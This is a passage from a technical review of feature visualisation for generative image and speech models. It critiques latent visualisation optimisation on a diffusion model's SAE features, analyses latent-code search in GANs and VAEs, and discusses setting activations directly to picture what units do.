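| SAE feature 9984 | 10.6 | Maximum of 3–4 | Strokes running from top left to bottom right |
| SAE feature 10331 | 6.7 | Not given | A human figure at two of three peaks |

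The dataset examples for raw channel 25 were all animals, but of several species. Those for SAE feature 10331 contained human figures in various styles, matching the optimised pictures. This feature also shows a weakness in choosing time-steps by how often a feature is active. Its strongest activation came at the one of its three peaks where it was active least often, and at another peak the search hardly moved from the starting image.

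Feature 9984 is the most interesting case because the search seems to have revealed something that other methods missed. The optimised pictures showed diagonal strokes at all three peaks and across seeds, while steering gave greyish images without any consistent diagonal. The feature's dataset examples have no object or texture in common, but they seem to share a diagonal once one knows to look for it.

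### Problems with the evidence

Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the poor pictures from raw channels to adversarial maxima found by the search. Their evidence is that the activations were far above the normal range, with raw channel 25 reaching about three to five times its usual level. But SAE feature 9984 reached about three times its normal maximum, and they treat its pictures as a success. If unusually high activation is a sign of an adversarial result, it counts against both. Feature 9984 differs because its diagonal strokes look coherent and fit the examples, so the case for LVO depends on those judgements and not on the activation figures.

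The optimised picture depends on the steered image it started from, particularly after a search of only 100 steps. For feature 27, strong steering alone produced clear flowers, so the search may have added little. Freund's VAE experiments had the same problem, since they worked best when the starting code already contained part of the answer. Szokalski and Modrzejewski were aware of the risk and chose a steering strength that they thought would not simply determine the result.

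Feature 9984 is less open to this objection, because its steered images had no clear diagonal. Perhaps the start contributes only a plausible latent and the search supplies the content. Starting the search from an image steered for a different feature would test this. If the diagonal still appeared, it would have to come from feature 9984. LVO's published comparison only compares the steered start with random noise, so it can't separate the start's contribution from the search's.

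It is also unclear whether a random start must fail. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned one group of settings at a time and compared the starts before tuning the spectral filter, the random transformations and the penalties. They did not report a random start with the full set of remedies. In a classifier, *SALVE* began from random noise and obtained the texture of a golf ball from an SAE feature. That feature came from the last pooled layer of a ten-class network, which is an easier target than a middle layer of a denoiser, but the result shows that SAE features don't always need a steered start.

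Agreement with the dataset examples is also weaker evidence than it seems. SAE feature 14 looked like a muddy crowd under weak regularisation and like cables under stronger regularisation. Szokalski and Modrzejewski preferred the cables because they matched the dataset examples, and they interpret the change as an escape from an uninterpretable local peak. They may be right, but if researchers use the examples to choose the settings, the later match between pictures and examples is partly a result of that choice.

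The choice of case studies is another concern. Calibration covered the first 30 raw channels and the first 30 SAE features, and the paper's list of limitations gives these as its scope. But of the six SAE features it presents as successes, only feature 14 comes from that group. The other five are numbered between 9984 and 10538. The paper doesn't explain how these were chosen or report how many features the researchers looked at. It reports that "many" features gave clear pictures, but without a count this could mean most of the dictionary or a small part of it.

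This selection also affects the comparison between raw channels and SAE features. Szokalski and Modrzejewski regard it as a controlled test, in which any difference in interpretability comes from the SAE. However, they used different regularisation and steering strengths for the two and chose the examples by hand. In the appendix, several raw channels gave recognisable pictures of hills, leaves or feathers. A fairer test would take random samples of both and have someone judge the pictures without knowing which was which.

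Diagonals also appear more often than one would expect. Feature 15 gave diagonal green strokes, and the cables of feature 14 also ran diagonally. The layer may contain several features for diagonal structure, or the search itself may favour such patterns. Using five seeds helps avoid mistaking an effect of the seed for an effect of the feature. In the steering trials, for example, a house-like shape on one raw channel was traced to the seed because it also appeared on unrelated channels. But using several seeds can't reveal a bias present in every search.

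Mirroring images from left to right is an easy way to test the claim about feature 9984 without relying on visual judgement. It reverses their diagonals but keeps their objects, colours and textures. If the feature responds to diagonals from top left to bottom right, its activation should fall when the researcher mirrors its top-activating examples and the optimised pictures. Repeating the test on a sample of other features would show how much mirroring lowers activation in general.

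### Whether steering is as uninformative as it looked

LVO is most useful if steering can't provide the same information. Szokalski and Modrzejewski argue that steering shows the effects of an active feature, while LVO shows what activates it. In their case studies, steering gave grey or generic images.

Other researchers have had more success. Cywiński and Deja steered the same fine-tuned model with an empty prompt, using features for artistic styles, and the images clearly took on those styles. They used an SAE from a neighbouring layer with more influence on style, and selected features that were much more active for one style than for the rest. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) also reports that switching on SAE features produced interpretable changes in three other text-to-image models. The failure in LVO may therefore be particular to its features, its layer or its steering strength.

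For SAE features, Szokalski and Modrzejewski set the steering strength γ to 500. Feature 9984 has a normal maximum of 3 to 4, so their formula would add a vector of length 1,500 to 2,000. Activation vectors at this layer normally have a length of about 100, according to *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026). If the formula describes what the program did, the steered activations were far off-distribution, and grey images would be expected. However, the reported trials don't fit this reading well, because most features showed no visible effect below a γ of 500. The effective scale may have been smaller than the formula implies.

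Cassano and colleagues studied the opposite intervention, in which a large negative multiplier suppresses a feature to remove an object from the image. With the SAE that LVO uses, a typical multiplier pushed 27.6% of activation values outside their normal range. An automated judge found visible artefacts in 57% of the resulting images, compared with 2% of images generated without intervention. They then used the features only to locate the object and replaced the activation vectors there with vectors from elsewhere in the same image, which reduced the share of images with artefacts to 16.3%.

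They conclude that SAE features are good at detecting concepts but often bad at controlling them. This gives some support to LVO's search, which depends on what a feature detects, but casts doubt on its starting images, which depend on control.

The results of Tinaz and colleagues give another reason why a feature may detect a property without controlling it. Composition is largely settled after the early stages of generation. A feature that is active only later could respond to a diagonal layout without being able to produce one. In that case, steering the feature would reveal nothing, even at a suitable strength.

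### Other ways of using diffusion models for visualisation

Much recent work that combines diffusion models with feature visualisation uses the diffusion model to study another network. *DEXTER* (2025) keeps Stable Diffusion frozen and searches for a text prompt whose image activates chosen neurons in a classifier. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) adjusts each denoising step so that the final image produces a specified set of features in another network.

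One idea from this work could still help with the problem of the steered start. Zhou and colleagues do not look for the single image with the highest activation. They sample from a distribution of images,

q(x) = p(x) · exp( β s(x) ) / Z

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation, and Z makes the total equal 1. With β = 1, an image with an activation of 3 becomes about 20 times as likely, relative to one with an activation of 0, as it was before. An adversarial image with an activation of 10 gains a factor of about 22,000, but it remains rare if natural images are millions of times more common to begin with. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images as measured by KL divergence.

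Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model to approximate p. In principle, a diffusion model could also approximate p when its own features are being visualised, much as Freund's VAE supplied the images for its own visualisation. The model would then keep the images realistic at every step of the search, and the search would not need to start from a steered image.

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses words instead of pictures to interpret activations. A language model receives the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and answers questions about the image being generated. It could answer correctly before the content became visible in the decoded intermediate images. Its accuracy was consistently low when it received no activations, or activations from a different image, so its answers did not come from the questions alone. LVO has no comparable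 control. But the language model describes the activations as a whole, so its answers don't show what any single unit responds to.

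## Generators and decoders: searching the latent space for what excites a unit

Unlike the denoiser that LVO studies, a GAN generator or a VAE decoder usually receives a plain list of numbers. The most literal way to apply feature visualisation to such a network is to search for the list that most excites a unit,

z∗ = argmax over z of ( g(z) − R(z) )

and then look at G(z∗), the image the network makes from it. Here g(z) is the activation of a hidden unit when the network receives the code z, and R(z) is a penalty on unusual codes. This looks like a small change from the classifier formula, but the search tends to end at codes that the network would never receive in normal use. The finished image also shows everything that the code determines, and the unit may account for only a small part of it.

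### Searching a generator's codes on behalf of a classifier

Researchers first searched a generator's codes in order to visualise classifiers. In their 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues called the method deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM). Its objective is

y∗ = argmax over y of ( a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ )

where y is the code, ‖y‖ is its length and a is the activation of a unit in the classifier. A small penalty worked best, with λ = 0.005.

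The generator had learned to rebuild images from the 4,096 activations of an upper layer of a classifier called CaffeNet. A code is therefore a list of activations, and there was no prior over which lists are plausible. To compensate, Nguyen and colleagues ran validation images through CaffeNet, measured the standard deviation σ of each activation, and clipped each value to between 0 and 3σ during the search. This improved the images substantially.

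Codes from fully connected layers gave coherent objects, whereas codes from convolutional layers typically gave pictures full of repeated fragments. Each value in a convolutional code affects only a small part of the image, so nothing coordinates the parts.

To test whether the generator would make any unit's picture look natural, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs had their quarters shuffled for the first classifier, their colour channels swapped for the second, and a blur applied for the third. The pictures generated for the altered classes reproduced these changes, so they reflected what the classifiers had learned and not only the generator's tendency to produce natural-looking images.

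*GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (2019) searches the codes of an ordinary GAN, which do have a prior, and replaces the length penalty with a reward of λ log p(z). The paper argues that, if the generator is well trained, the probability of a code should be roughly proportional to that of its image. This argument leaves out how much the generator stretches the latent space. If a small region of codes maps to a wide variety of images, each of those images is less probable than its code's probability would imply.

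### When the unit is inside the generator

When the unit is in the generator, the search adjusts a code and never involves the finished image, so most of the 2017 recipe's remedies don't make sense. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels keeps its content, but neighbouring latent variables have no special connection, so shifting a code by a few places gives an unrelated code. Blurring, total variation and Fourier coordinates fail for the same reason. The search has to penalise or limit the code itself, which requires knowing which codes are typical.

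We can work out exactly where the search ends for units in the first layer. This layer usually multiplies the code by a matrix, so before any rectifier, each unit computes a weighted sum v·z plus a constant. Deeper units respond to the code in more complicated ways, but the linear case shows the main difficulty.

### Where normal codes lie

Suppose the code has 512 variables, a common size for GANs, and the prior is standard normal. The probability density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it is about 10¹¹¹ times as high at the origin, its peak, as at a typical code. Yet almost no random code falls near the origin. The squared length is the sum of 512 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 512, and the length is about 22.6. For n variables, *Diamond in the rough* (2021) gives an average length of about √(n − ½) and a variance of about ½. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.7,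 and fewer than one code in ten thousand is shorter than 20.

The density is highest at the origin, but a typical sample lies far from it because the volume available at distance r grows as r⁵¹¹. This growth outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 22.6.

Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018), in *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models*, point out that training almost never samples near the origin, so images generated from there may be unrealistic. Even the midpoint between two random codes, with a length of about 16, is too close to the origin. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, mention that such blends can produce, for example, all-green images.

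An L2 penalty pulls the search towards this badly trained region. Under a standard normal prior, a reward of λ log p(z) amounts to a penalty of (λ/2)‖z‖². For a linear unit g(z) = v·z, where v has length 1, the best code is then v/λ, which has length 1/λ. Setting λ = 1 gives a length of 1, which codes drawn from the prior almost never have. A typical length requires a λ of about 0.044. Without any penalty, the gradient is v everywhere, so every step adds the same amount and the search diverges.

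It would be better to penalise unusual lengths than large ones. The log probability of a length r is 511 log r − r²/2, plus a constant, and adding this to the linear unit's activation gives a best code of length 23.1. Another option is to rescale the code to length 22.6 after every step. *SABLE* (2026) restricts a different kind of latent search to the sphere of radius √D, where D is the number of variables, because unusual lengths can degrade the images. Some generators, such as the progressive GAN, normalise each code before using it, so the code's original length doesn't affect any unit (*Inspirational Adversarial Image Generation*, 2019).

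For a VAE, researchers can measure the typical length by encoding real images. *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate* (2026) did this for one VAE and found an average of 7.98 with a spread of 0.71. Measuring is useful because the lengths don't always match the prior. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) reports average lengths of 94% and 95% of √D for two image autoencoders, but only 35% for a third.

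The same paper swapped the lengths and directions of pairs of latents. Giving one latent the other's length left the decoded image almost unchanged, but giving it the other's direction changed the image almost as much as replacing the whole latent. Fixing the length therefore leaves most of the problem unsolved, at least for these autoencoders.

### Why a typical length is not enough

On the sphere of radius 22.6, the linear unit reaches its maximum activation of 22.6 at z∗ = 22.6v. Over random codes, v·z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so this maximum is 22.6 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 1,000 random codes reaches about 3.2 on average, and the best of a million about 4.9. The chance that a random code reaches 22.6 is less than one in 10¹¹⁰.

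How strange z∗ looks depends on v. If v puts all its weight on one variable, that variable is 22.6 and the others are 0, which is easy to notice. If v weights all the variables equally, each is 1. No single value is unusual and the length is right, but 512 random numbers would never all be the same.

Bodin and colleagues tried constant codes of this kind on a diffusion model and a flow-matching model, which also generates images from noise. They scaled the codes to the most likely length, but neither model produced a proper image. Random codes scaled to the same length worked well. Bodin and colleagues conclude that a code also needs the other characteristics of a random sample, and recommend checking for them with standard normality tests. They didn't run these experiments on GANs or VAEs, but the argument about the prior applies to them too.

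A normality test can still miss the problem. If the entries of v are scattered like normal random numbers, z∗ passes because it looks like any other random code, and every random code lies about 22.6 standard deviations out along its own direction. But the generator passes v·z to its later layers, which would practically never have received a value above 6 in training, so the hidden activation can be far off-distribution. A researcher should therefore compare g(z∗) with the unit's activations on random codes as well as testing z∗ itself.

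Researchers have met similar difficulties when optimising the starting noise of text-to-image models to raise an image-quality score. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) penalises more kinds of departure from Gaussian noise than the range and moment penalties in LVO do. This produced fewer poor images with high scores, but the paper warns that a low penalty doesn't guarantee that the noise is Gaussian. *MIRA* (2025) argues that penalties on the noise are insufficient in principle, because a tiny change to the noise can produce a very different image.

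One way to avoid extreme activations is to aim for a value the unit reaches in normal use. For the linear unit, we can take a random code z₀ and add (3.2 − v·z₀) times v. The activation is then exactly 3.2, the code is unchanged in every direction perpendicular to v, and its length typically increases only from 22.6 to about 22.8.

Another solution is to add noise at every step. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe activation maximisation as sampling, where each step combines a move towards higher activation, a move towards more probable codes, and random noise. DGN-AM leaves out the noise, while a later method by some of the same researchers includes it and produces more varied pictures. Noise also makes the L2 penalty appropriate. The penalty pulls the code inwards and the noise pushes it outwards, so with the right amount of noise they balance near the typical length. If the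 search follows the gradient of 3g(z) + log p(z) with this noise added, a linear unit's activation averages 3 and the code stays random in all other directions. Zhou and colleagues sample from the same kind of distribution when they visualise features of vision models.

*ORIGEN* (2025) also found that ascent without added noise performed poorly in a search for starting noise that would make objects face a given direction, even with a penalty on starting noise of unusual length. The paper suggests that the search kept getting stuck at poor local peaks.

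These problems are much smaller in a VAE with few latent variables. With 10 variables, the typical length of a latent vector is about 3.1, so a linear unit's highest activation on the sphere of that radius is no greater than its highest activation across 1,000 random samples.

### Ranking samples instead of optimising

A generator can produce as many samples as we need, so we can also find out what excites a unit by drawing random codes and ranking them by how strongly they activate it. *GAN Dissection* uses top-activating images in this way. With a classifier, such examples have to come from a set of photographs, which may not include everything the unit responds to. A generator's samples come from the same distribution of codes used in training.

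Ranking also takes less compute than optimisation. One forward pass gives the activations of every unit in a layer, so 1,000 passes provide examples for all of them. Optimisation needs a separate search for each unit, often with hundreds of steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. Ranking has no step size or penalty to tune, and its samples show how often each unit is active, which optimisation can't. *Toward A Neuro-inspired Creative Decoder* (2019) measures this for the neurons of a VAE decoder by counting the inputs on which each one exceeds a threshold.

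Optimisation has the advantage over sampling when a unit is rarely active. A unit that responds to one code in a million will probably not activate in 1,000 samples. Such units may be worth finding because some could cause flaws in the images. *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (2021) analyses a simple GAN and argues that, if a unit consistently makes images look fake to the discriminator, training shrinks the region of latent space in which it is active. However, a gradient search may also have trouble finding these regions. If a rectifier sets the unit's output to zero at the starting code, the gradient is zero and the search can't begin. Maximising the value before the rectifier avoids this.

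Another advantage of optimisation with classifiers is that an image optimised from noise can leave out incidental things, such as the grass under a lawn mower. This advantage largely disappears with a generator, because it turns almost any code into a complete scene. The image from z∗ will therefore include the grass, just as a random sample would.

I expect ranking to be the better starting point for most units. A researcher could then start the ascent from the highest-ranked samples, keeping the activation within a plausible range, to see whether optimisation adds anything.

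### What else the picture shows

Suppose a generator of church photographs has a unit that helps draw windows. The image G(z∗) might show a church with tall windows, a blue sky and bare trees. The code determines all of these, and the image doesn't show which of them depend on the unit. Running the search from several starting codes helps a little, because anything that varies between the results is probably incidental. But if churches with large windows usually have blue skies in the training data, a blue sky may appear every time.

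A partial remedy is to ablate the unit and generate the image again from the same code. If the windows disappear from G(z∗) and the sky remains, the unit contributes to the windows. *GAN Dissection* makes this kind of comparison by setting units to zero and measuring the average effect on many images.

If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because z∗ probably also excites other units that draw windows, and these may be enough to keep the windows in place. Zero may also be an unusual value for the unit, in which case ablation takes the later layers off-distribution. If the search has pushed the activation to many times its normal level, removing it may change the image far more than the unit does in normal use. Ablating the unit on a top-activating random sample avoids this last problem, but then the researcher no longer needs z∗.

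### StyleGAN's latent spaces

A search could take place at several points in a StyleGAN generator. A small mapping network first turns a random code z, from the space Z, into another vector, w, in the space W. The image starts from a fixed array of learned numbers. At each layer, w determines a "style" that adjusts the strength of the channels, and a separate noise input adds random variation to details such as strands of hair.

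Searching Z has the advantage of a known prior. The distribution in W has no simple formula, but researchers can sample it by passing random codes through the mapping network. *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, which used StyleGAN2 to generate images for a face classifier, started its search at the average w and penalised the squared distance from it. Most results were believable faces, but they began to look like caricatures when the penalty was weak. The search resampled the noise inputs at every step, so it couldn't use them to create fine patterns that excite a unit.

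The extended space W+ allows a different w at every layer. A StyleGAN that makes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 18 of these inputs, each with 512 numbers, so a search in W+ can adjust 9,216 numbers instead of 512. All the layers normally receive the same w, so most points in W+ are off-distribution.

Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, searched the W+ space of a StyleGAN trained on human faces for codes that reproduce given images. They could reproduce cats, dogs and paintings as well as faces. A recognisable picture from W+ is therefore weak evidence about what the generator normally produces. If a search of W+ for images that excite a unit in a face generator returned a cat, it wouldn't follow that the unit represents cats.

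W+ causes a further problem when the unit belongs to the generator. The styles of layers after the unit don't affect its activation, so their gradient is zero and they keep their starting values, but they still influence the colours and textures of the final image. In W, the later styles change during the search, but only because they share a vector with the earlier ones. Herdt and Maass describe a related limitation of painting with activations in StyleGAN2, where the structure that an activation produces also depends on the styles that enter later. A researcher could generate the image with several sets of later styles and look for what stays the same.

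### Discrete codes

Some autoencoders use codes that can't change gradually. In a vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE), introduced by van den Oord and colleagues in 2017, the encoder produces a grid of vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. An image corresponds to a grid of whole numbers, for example 32 by 32 positions with 512 possible entries per position. Plain gradient ascent is not defined over such a code, because there is no small step from entry 17 to entry 18, and the two may have nothing in common.

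A researcher could ignore the codebook and adjust the vectors that enter the decoder, but the result would usually lie between entries, where the decoder has had no training. *Inspirational Adversarial Image Generation* describes a similar shortcut for GANs that take a class label as well as a code, searching for a continuous vector even though the label should be discrete. Replacing each vector with its nearest entry after every step keeps the code valid, but if the step is small, the vector may return to the entry it started from.

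Another option is to change one position at a time and keep the changes that raise the activation. The full grid allows 523,264 single changes, too many to try at every step. But a unit at one position of an early decoder layer may depend on only nine neighbouring entries, which leaves 4,599. The gradient can also help choose which changes to try first. None of this ensures that the entries fit together, so the search would still need a model of which grids are plausible. VQ-VAEs usually come with a second network that learns this to generate new images. Ranking that network's samples by how strongly they activate the unit avoids the gradient problem.

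### The closest published work

There appears to be no published study that optimises latent codes to excite the hidden units of a GAN generator or a VAE decoder. This may be partly because researchers have focused on other networks. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) states that virtually all research applying unit-level techniques has concerned discriminative networks such as classifiers. Researchers who do study generators also have an easier method, which is to change an activation directly and look at the output.

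The closest work samples codes according to which of the generator's units they activate. Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2019), in *An Efficient Explorative Sampling Considering the Generative Boundaries*, treat each unit as dividing the latent space in two, with a boundary where its value is zero. Codes on the same side of every boundary activate the same units. Since a layer has thousands of boundaries, Jeon and colleagues first find a small set of units that can approximately reproduce a given image. They then explore from that image's code in small steps, rejecting any step that crosses one of those units' boundaries.

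They tested the method on a DCGAN trained on handwritten digits and on progressive GANs trained on churches and celebrity faces. Images from one region had more in common than images from a simple ball around the starting code. For example, one set of faces shared a hair colour and head angle but differed in hairstyle, and one set of churches shared a composition and cloudy weather.

Jeon and colleagues avoid the extreme activations that a maximising search produces, but their results describe a combination of units near one starting image. The method would be much less informative for a single unit. For a linear unit with a mean of zero, half of all random codes lie on the active side of the boundary, so the samples would have little in common unless the researcher set a higher threshold.

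## The case for setting the activation and looking at the output

Herdt and Maass argue that a generator makes the search unnecessary, because a person can already interpret its output. A researcher can set a hidden layer to the pattern of activity they want to picture, run the remaining layers once and look at the image. One forward pass is fast enough to make pictures interactively. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) used the same shortcut to picture a classifier's activations. A trained linear map converted them into activations that StyleGAN2 could use, and StyleGAN2 took 0.034 seconds per image on average.

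The argument about cost is sound, but a forward pass and a search provide different information.

### What excites a unit and what a unit does

Activation maximisation shows what excites a unit, while setting the activation shows what the unit does to the output. Suppose a generator of church pictures has a unit with activation

h = 2n + c

where n is 1 if the earlier layers have prepared a night scene and c is 1 if they have prepared a church. Otherwise they are 0. The later layers use h only to add 0.3h to the yellow of the window panes. A search for what excites the unit ends at churches at night, where h is 3. Setting h to 3 in a daytime picture of a church raises the added yellow from 0.3 to 0.9 and leaves the sky blue. A researcher might label the unit "night" after the search and "lit windows" after the forward pass, and both labels would be right. If the later layers subtracted 0.3h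 instead, the unit would darken the windows, which nobody could tell from a picture of a church at night.

Research on language models has found the same difference. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features tied to the words that activate them from features tied to the words the model produces. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared descriptions based on a feature's effects with descriptions based on its top-activating inputs. The effect-based descriptions were usually better at predicting the feature's effects and often only slightly worse at predicting what activates it.

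For images, the closest evidence comes from Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*. They raised or lowered SAE features of vision encoders and used a separate decoder to turn the altered activations into images. The photographs that most activated one feature suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. When the researchers raised the feature, the tail turned bright white, which resolved the ambiguity.

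They then tested how much such pictures help by giving a vision-language model evidence about a feature and having it pick which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. For bird photographs and the encoder DINOv3, it was right 66.3% of the time with top-activating examples alone and 68.2% with the altered images added. Adding photographs with low activation instead gave 73.0%, and adding both gave 74.8%. The gain from the altered images is small, and for DINOv3 on ImageNet they lowered accuracy. But the task measures knowledge of what activates a feature, so it probably understates the value of pictures that show what a feature does.

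The choice between measuring activations and measuring effects on the output also affects how many units appear to have a single meaning. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* measured effects on the output and scored all the units it examined as having a single meaning. A preliminary study by the same researchers measured activations and found that only 27% to 59% of units had a single meaning. However, the two studies scored different kinds of unit, and a score that gives every model 100% is probably too lenient to be useful.

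### From one position to a whole picture

Herdt and Maass visualise activation vectors, which hold the values of all channels at one position. They generate an image and copy the vector v at one position in a hidden layer, rather than sampling v from Gaussian noise, which would probably give an off-distribution vector. Then they overwrite every position in the layer with v and run the remaining layers, so the resulting picture depends on no other activation in that layer.

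A layer filled with copies of v does not come from a real forward pass, even though v itself does. Convolution treats all positions alike, so identical vectors produce a uniform next layer, except near the edges, where the network pads missing neighbours with zeros. Any variation in the final picture must therefore come from the edges or from the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds at each layer.

This also means that the method doesn't suit every generator. The first StyleGAN normalised each feature map, meaning the values of one channel at all positions. *Feature Proliferation* (2023) gives the formula as

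(xᵢ − μ(xᵢ)) / σ(xᵢ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of map i. In a uniform map, every value equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero whatever v contained. Normalisation would erase most of what the picture is supposed to show and leave mainly noise and edge effects. StyleGAN2 avoids this because it rescales the convolution weights instead. According to *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), the rescaling relies on assumptions about typical activations and not on what the maps actually contain.

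### Fur tiles, but an eye stretches

Filling the layer with one vector works well for fur, which covers the whole picture. Herdt and Maass call such vectors tileable. A vector taken from an eye gave one stretched eye along the top of the image and fur everywhere else. The eye's position suggests that it depended on the edge for contrast. In an ordinary image, an eye gets that contrast from the different activations around it.

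For these non-tileable vectors, Herdt and Maass write v into a grid of small blocks and leave the original activations between them. With blocks two positions wide, the eye vector produces rows of separate eyes. The drawback is that the picture depends on the host image as well as on v.

To sort vectors automatically, they generated 2,048 images and took one vector from a random position in each, using a layer with 16 × 16 positions. They pictured every vector twice, once by filling the layer and once with the grid, and passed both pictures to an image classifier, ResNet50. They averaged the classifier's activations over the areas that the blocks cover, which gave one vector per picture, a and b, and computed the cosine similarity

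cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A tileable vector should score high because fur in blocks resembles fur everywhere. The four highest-scoring and four lowest-scoring vectors fit this description. Herdt and Maass don't set a cut-off or report how the other scores were distributed, so tileable and non-tileable vectors could be two distinct kinds or the ends of a continuous scale.

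Herdt and Maass also compared block widths from one to five positions. They settled on two or three, because narrower blocks sometimes had no visible effect and wider ones stretched the structure. This choice probably won't generalise, since the best width should depend on the structure's size and the layer's resolution. In a 16 × 16 layer, two positions cover an eighth of the picture's width, which is a plausible width for an eye in an animal portrait. They recommend making both the filled picture and the grid picture for every vector.

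### Painting with activation vectors

The experiments used four GANs. Three were public StyleGAN2 models trained on wild animals (AFHQ Wild), churches (LSUN Church) and breast cancer tissue (BreCaHAD). Herdt and Maass built the fourth, the digipath GAN, for scans of stained tissue samples. They wanted images to train software that marks tumours. People normally have to outline the tumours in such training images by hand.

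Painting replaces activations only in chosen areas. The user draws a mask whose colours each stand for a vector from a library of tissue types. The program shrinks the mask to the 6 × 6 positions of a hidden layer, overwrites the marked positions and runs the rest of the network. The mask also serves as the image's annotation, although the GAN never trained on annotated images. When Herdt and Maass kept the vector and changed the noise, they got different images that still followed the mask. But the outlines are coarse, because each position covers 256 × 256 pixels of the finished image. Herdt and Maass did not train a tumour detector on these images, so the practical benefit is unproven.

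Painting is better evidence than filling because it puts a vector into a new setting. If an eye appears wherever someone paints the eye vector, the vector causes it. Painting also showed that the vectors contain more than the features they are labelled with. They include the stain of the sample they came from, so painting with vectors from differently stained samples produced images with two stains, which the fully trained GAN doesn't generate by itself.

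*GAN Dissection* inserts objects by forcing selected units on. Herdt and Maass replace every channel at once, so their pictures don't show which channels matter. To see what one unit does, a researcher could paint with v, change only that unit's value, paint again and compare the two images.

### Later inputs and judgement by eye

In StyleGAN2, the styles that enter after the painted layer can change the picture considerably. The StyleGAN2 paper notes that a style may amplify some feature maps by an order of magnitude or more. Herdt and Maass say the digipath GAN's decoder has no such extra inputs. But this GAN is a U-Net with skip connections, which normally carry activity from early layers directly to late ones, so the noise input may still influence how the painted tissue looks.

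Apart from the similarity score, Herdt and Maass evaluate the method only by looking at selected pictures. They don't count how many vectors gave a recognisable structure or ask independent judges to name what they see, so their examples show that the method can work but not how often.

### Generators of speech

Beguš and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, set the latent code instead of a hidden layer and followed the effect through every layer to the sound. One of their generators, a WaveGAN, turns 100 random numbers between −1 and 1 into about a second of audio. It was trained on 5,463 short pieces of English speech, 533 of which began with [s] followed by a consonant such as [p].

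In earlier work, Beguš used regression on labelled outputs to find latent variables related to [s]. Setting one of them, z₁₁, to −1 made [s] only modestly more common. When it was set to −15, far outside the training range, 87% of the outputs contained [s], and 96% did at −25.

To make a hidden layer readable, Beguš and Zhou average all its feature maps after the rectifier:

m(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ Cᵢ(t)

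Here Cᵢ(t) is the value of map i at time t and N is the number of maps. The result is a single curve that can be laid over the sound wave. Over 25 outputs, the vowel's length in the last hidden layer's curve matched its length in the sound almost exactly. Pitch appeared only in the later layers. In a deeper generator, its correlation with the pitch of the finished sound was 0.85 in the last hidden layer but 0.15 three layers earlier. One reason is that a layer with 256 values for one second of sound cannot directly represent vibrations faster than 128 per second. As z₁₁ moved towards −15, four values rose in the first layer, and in later layers these became the hiss of [s].

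This method shows where in the network a sound forms, which filling a single layer can't show. However, averaging hides what the individual units do. Beguš and Zhou found that single maps were "highly sporadic" and that the same map might encode different properties in different outputs. But when they clustered the maps over 1,000 outputs, one group was active almost only during [s].

The sounds remained clear even at values of −15, the kind of input that a search over latent codes should avoid. In *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously* (2022), a phonetician who was not an author labelled all 100 outputs as "greasy" when a code variable was set to 3 instead of 1. *CiwaGAN* (2023) also reports high audio quality far outside the training range.

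*Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer* (Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš, 2025) describes a property of these generators that may explain this. Apart from a constant, the first layer's output is a sum of weight matrices, one per latent variable, each multiplied by that variable's value. When z₁₁ is set to −15, its matrix outweighs the others, so the sound reflects almost only that variable and exaggerates its effect, which was modest in normal use. The word codes are also a favourable case, because training rewarded the generator for making them easy to recover from the sound.

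Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš then left out the latent code. They wrote a variable's weight matrix into the first layer, which has 1,024 channels at 16 points in time, and ran the remaining layers. The matrix for each of the nine word codes produced that code's word, while the matrices for ordinary noise variables produced no recognisable speech.

A single column of such a matrix, covering all channels at one point in time, is the counterpart of an activation vector. Some columns gave just a vowel, but three copies of one of these columns placed side by side gave an [s] and then the vowel. So did every mixture of two such columns from "suit" and "greasy". When Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš kept only 64 channels at a time, some groups gave only the vowel and others only the hiss. The column already contained the [s], but it became audible only next to another column. A layer filled with copies of an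 image vector may likewise show structures that the vector never produces in its original position. The columns are weights, though, and unlike the vectors of Herdt and Maass, they do not come from a real forward pass.

### What a test on a VAE would involve

Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš recommend trying their techniques on autoencoders. Herdt and Maass state that their method should also work for VAEs, but they tested only GANs. The framework for causal interventions in VAEs comes closest to a test. It includes activation patching, which replaces a neuron's activation with its value from another image, but it has no summary score for the results. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026), a later paper on such interventions, uses tabular data, so there are no images to look at.

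The decoder in that framework would be a good place to start. It expands 10 latent variables into a layer of 8 × 8 positions, then uses three transposed convolutions to produce an image of 64 × 64 pixels. It adds no styles or noise along the way, so the chosen layer alone determines the image.

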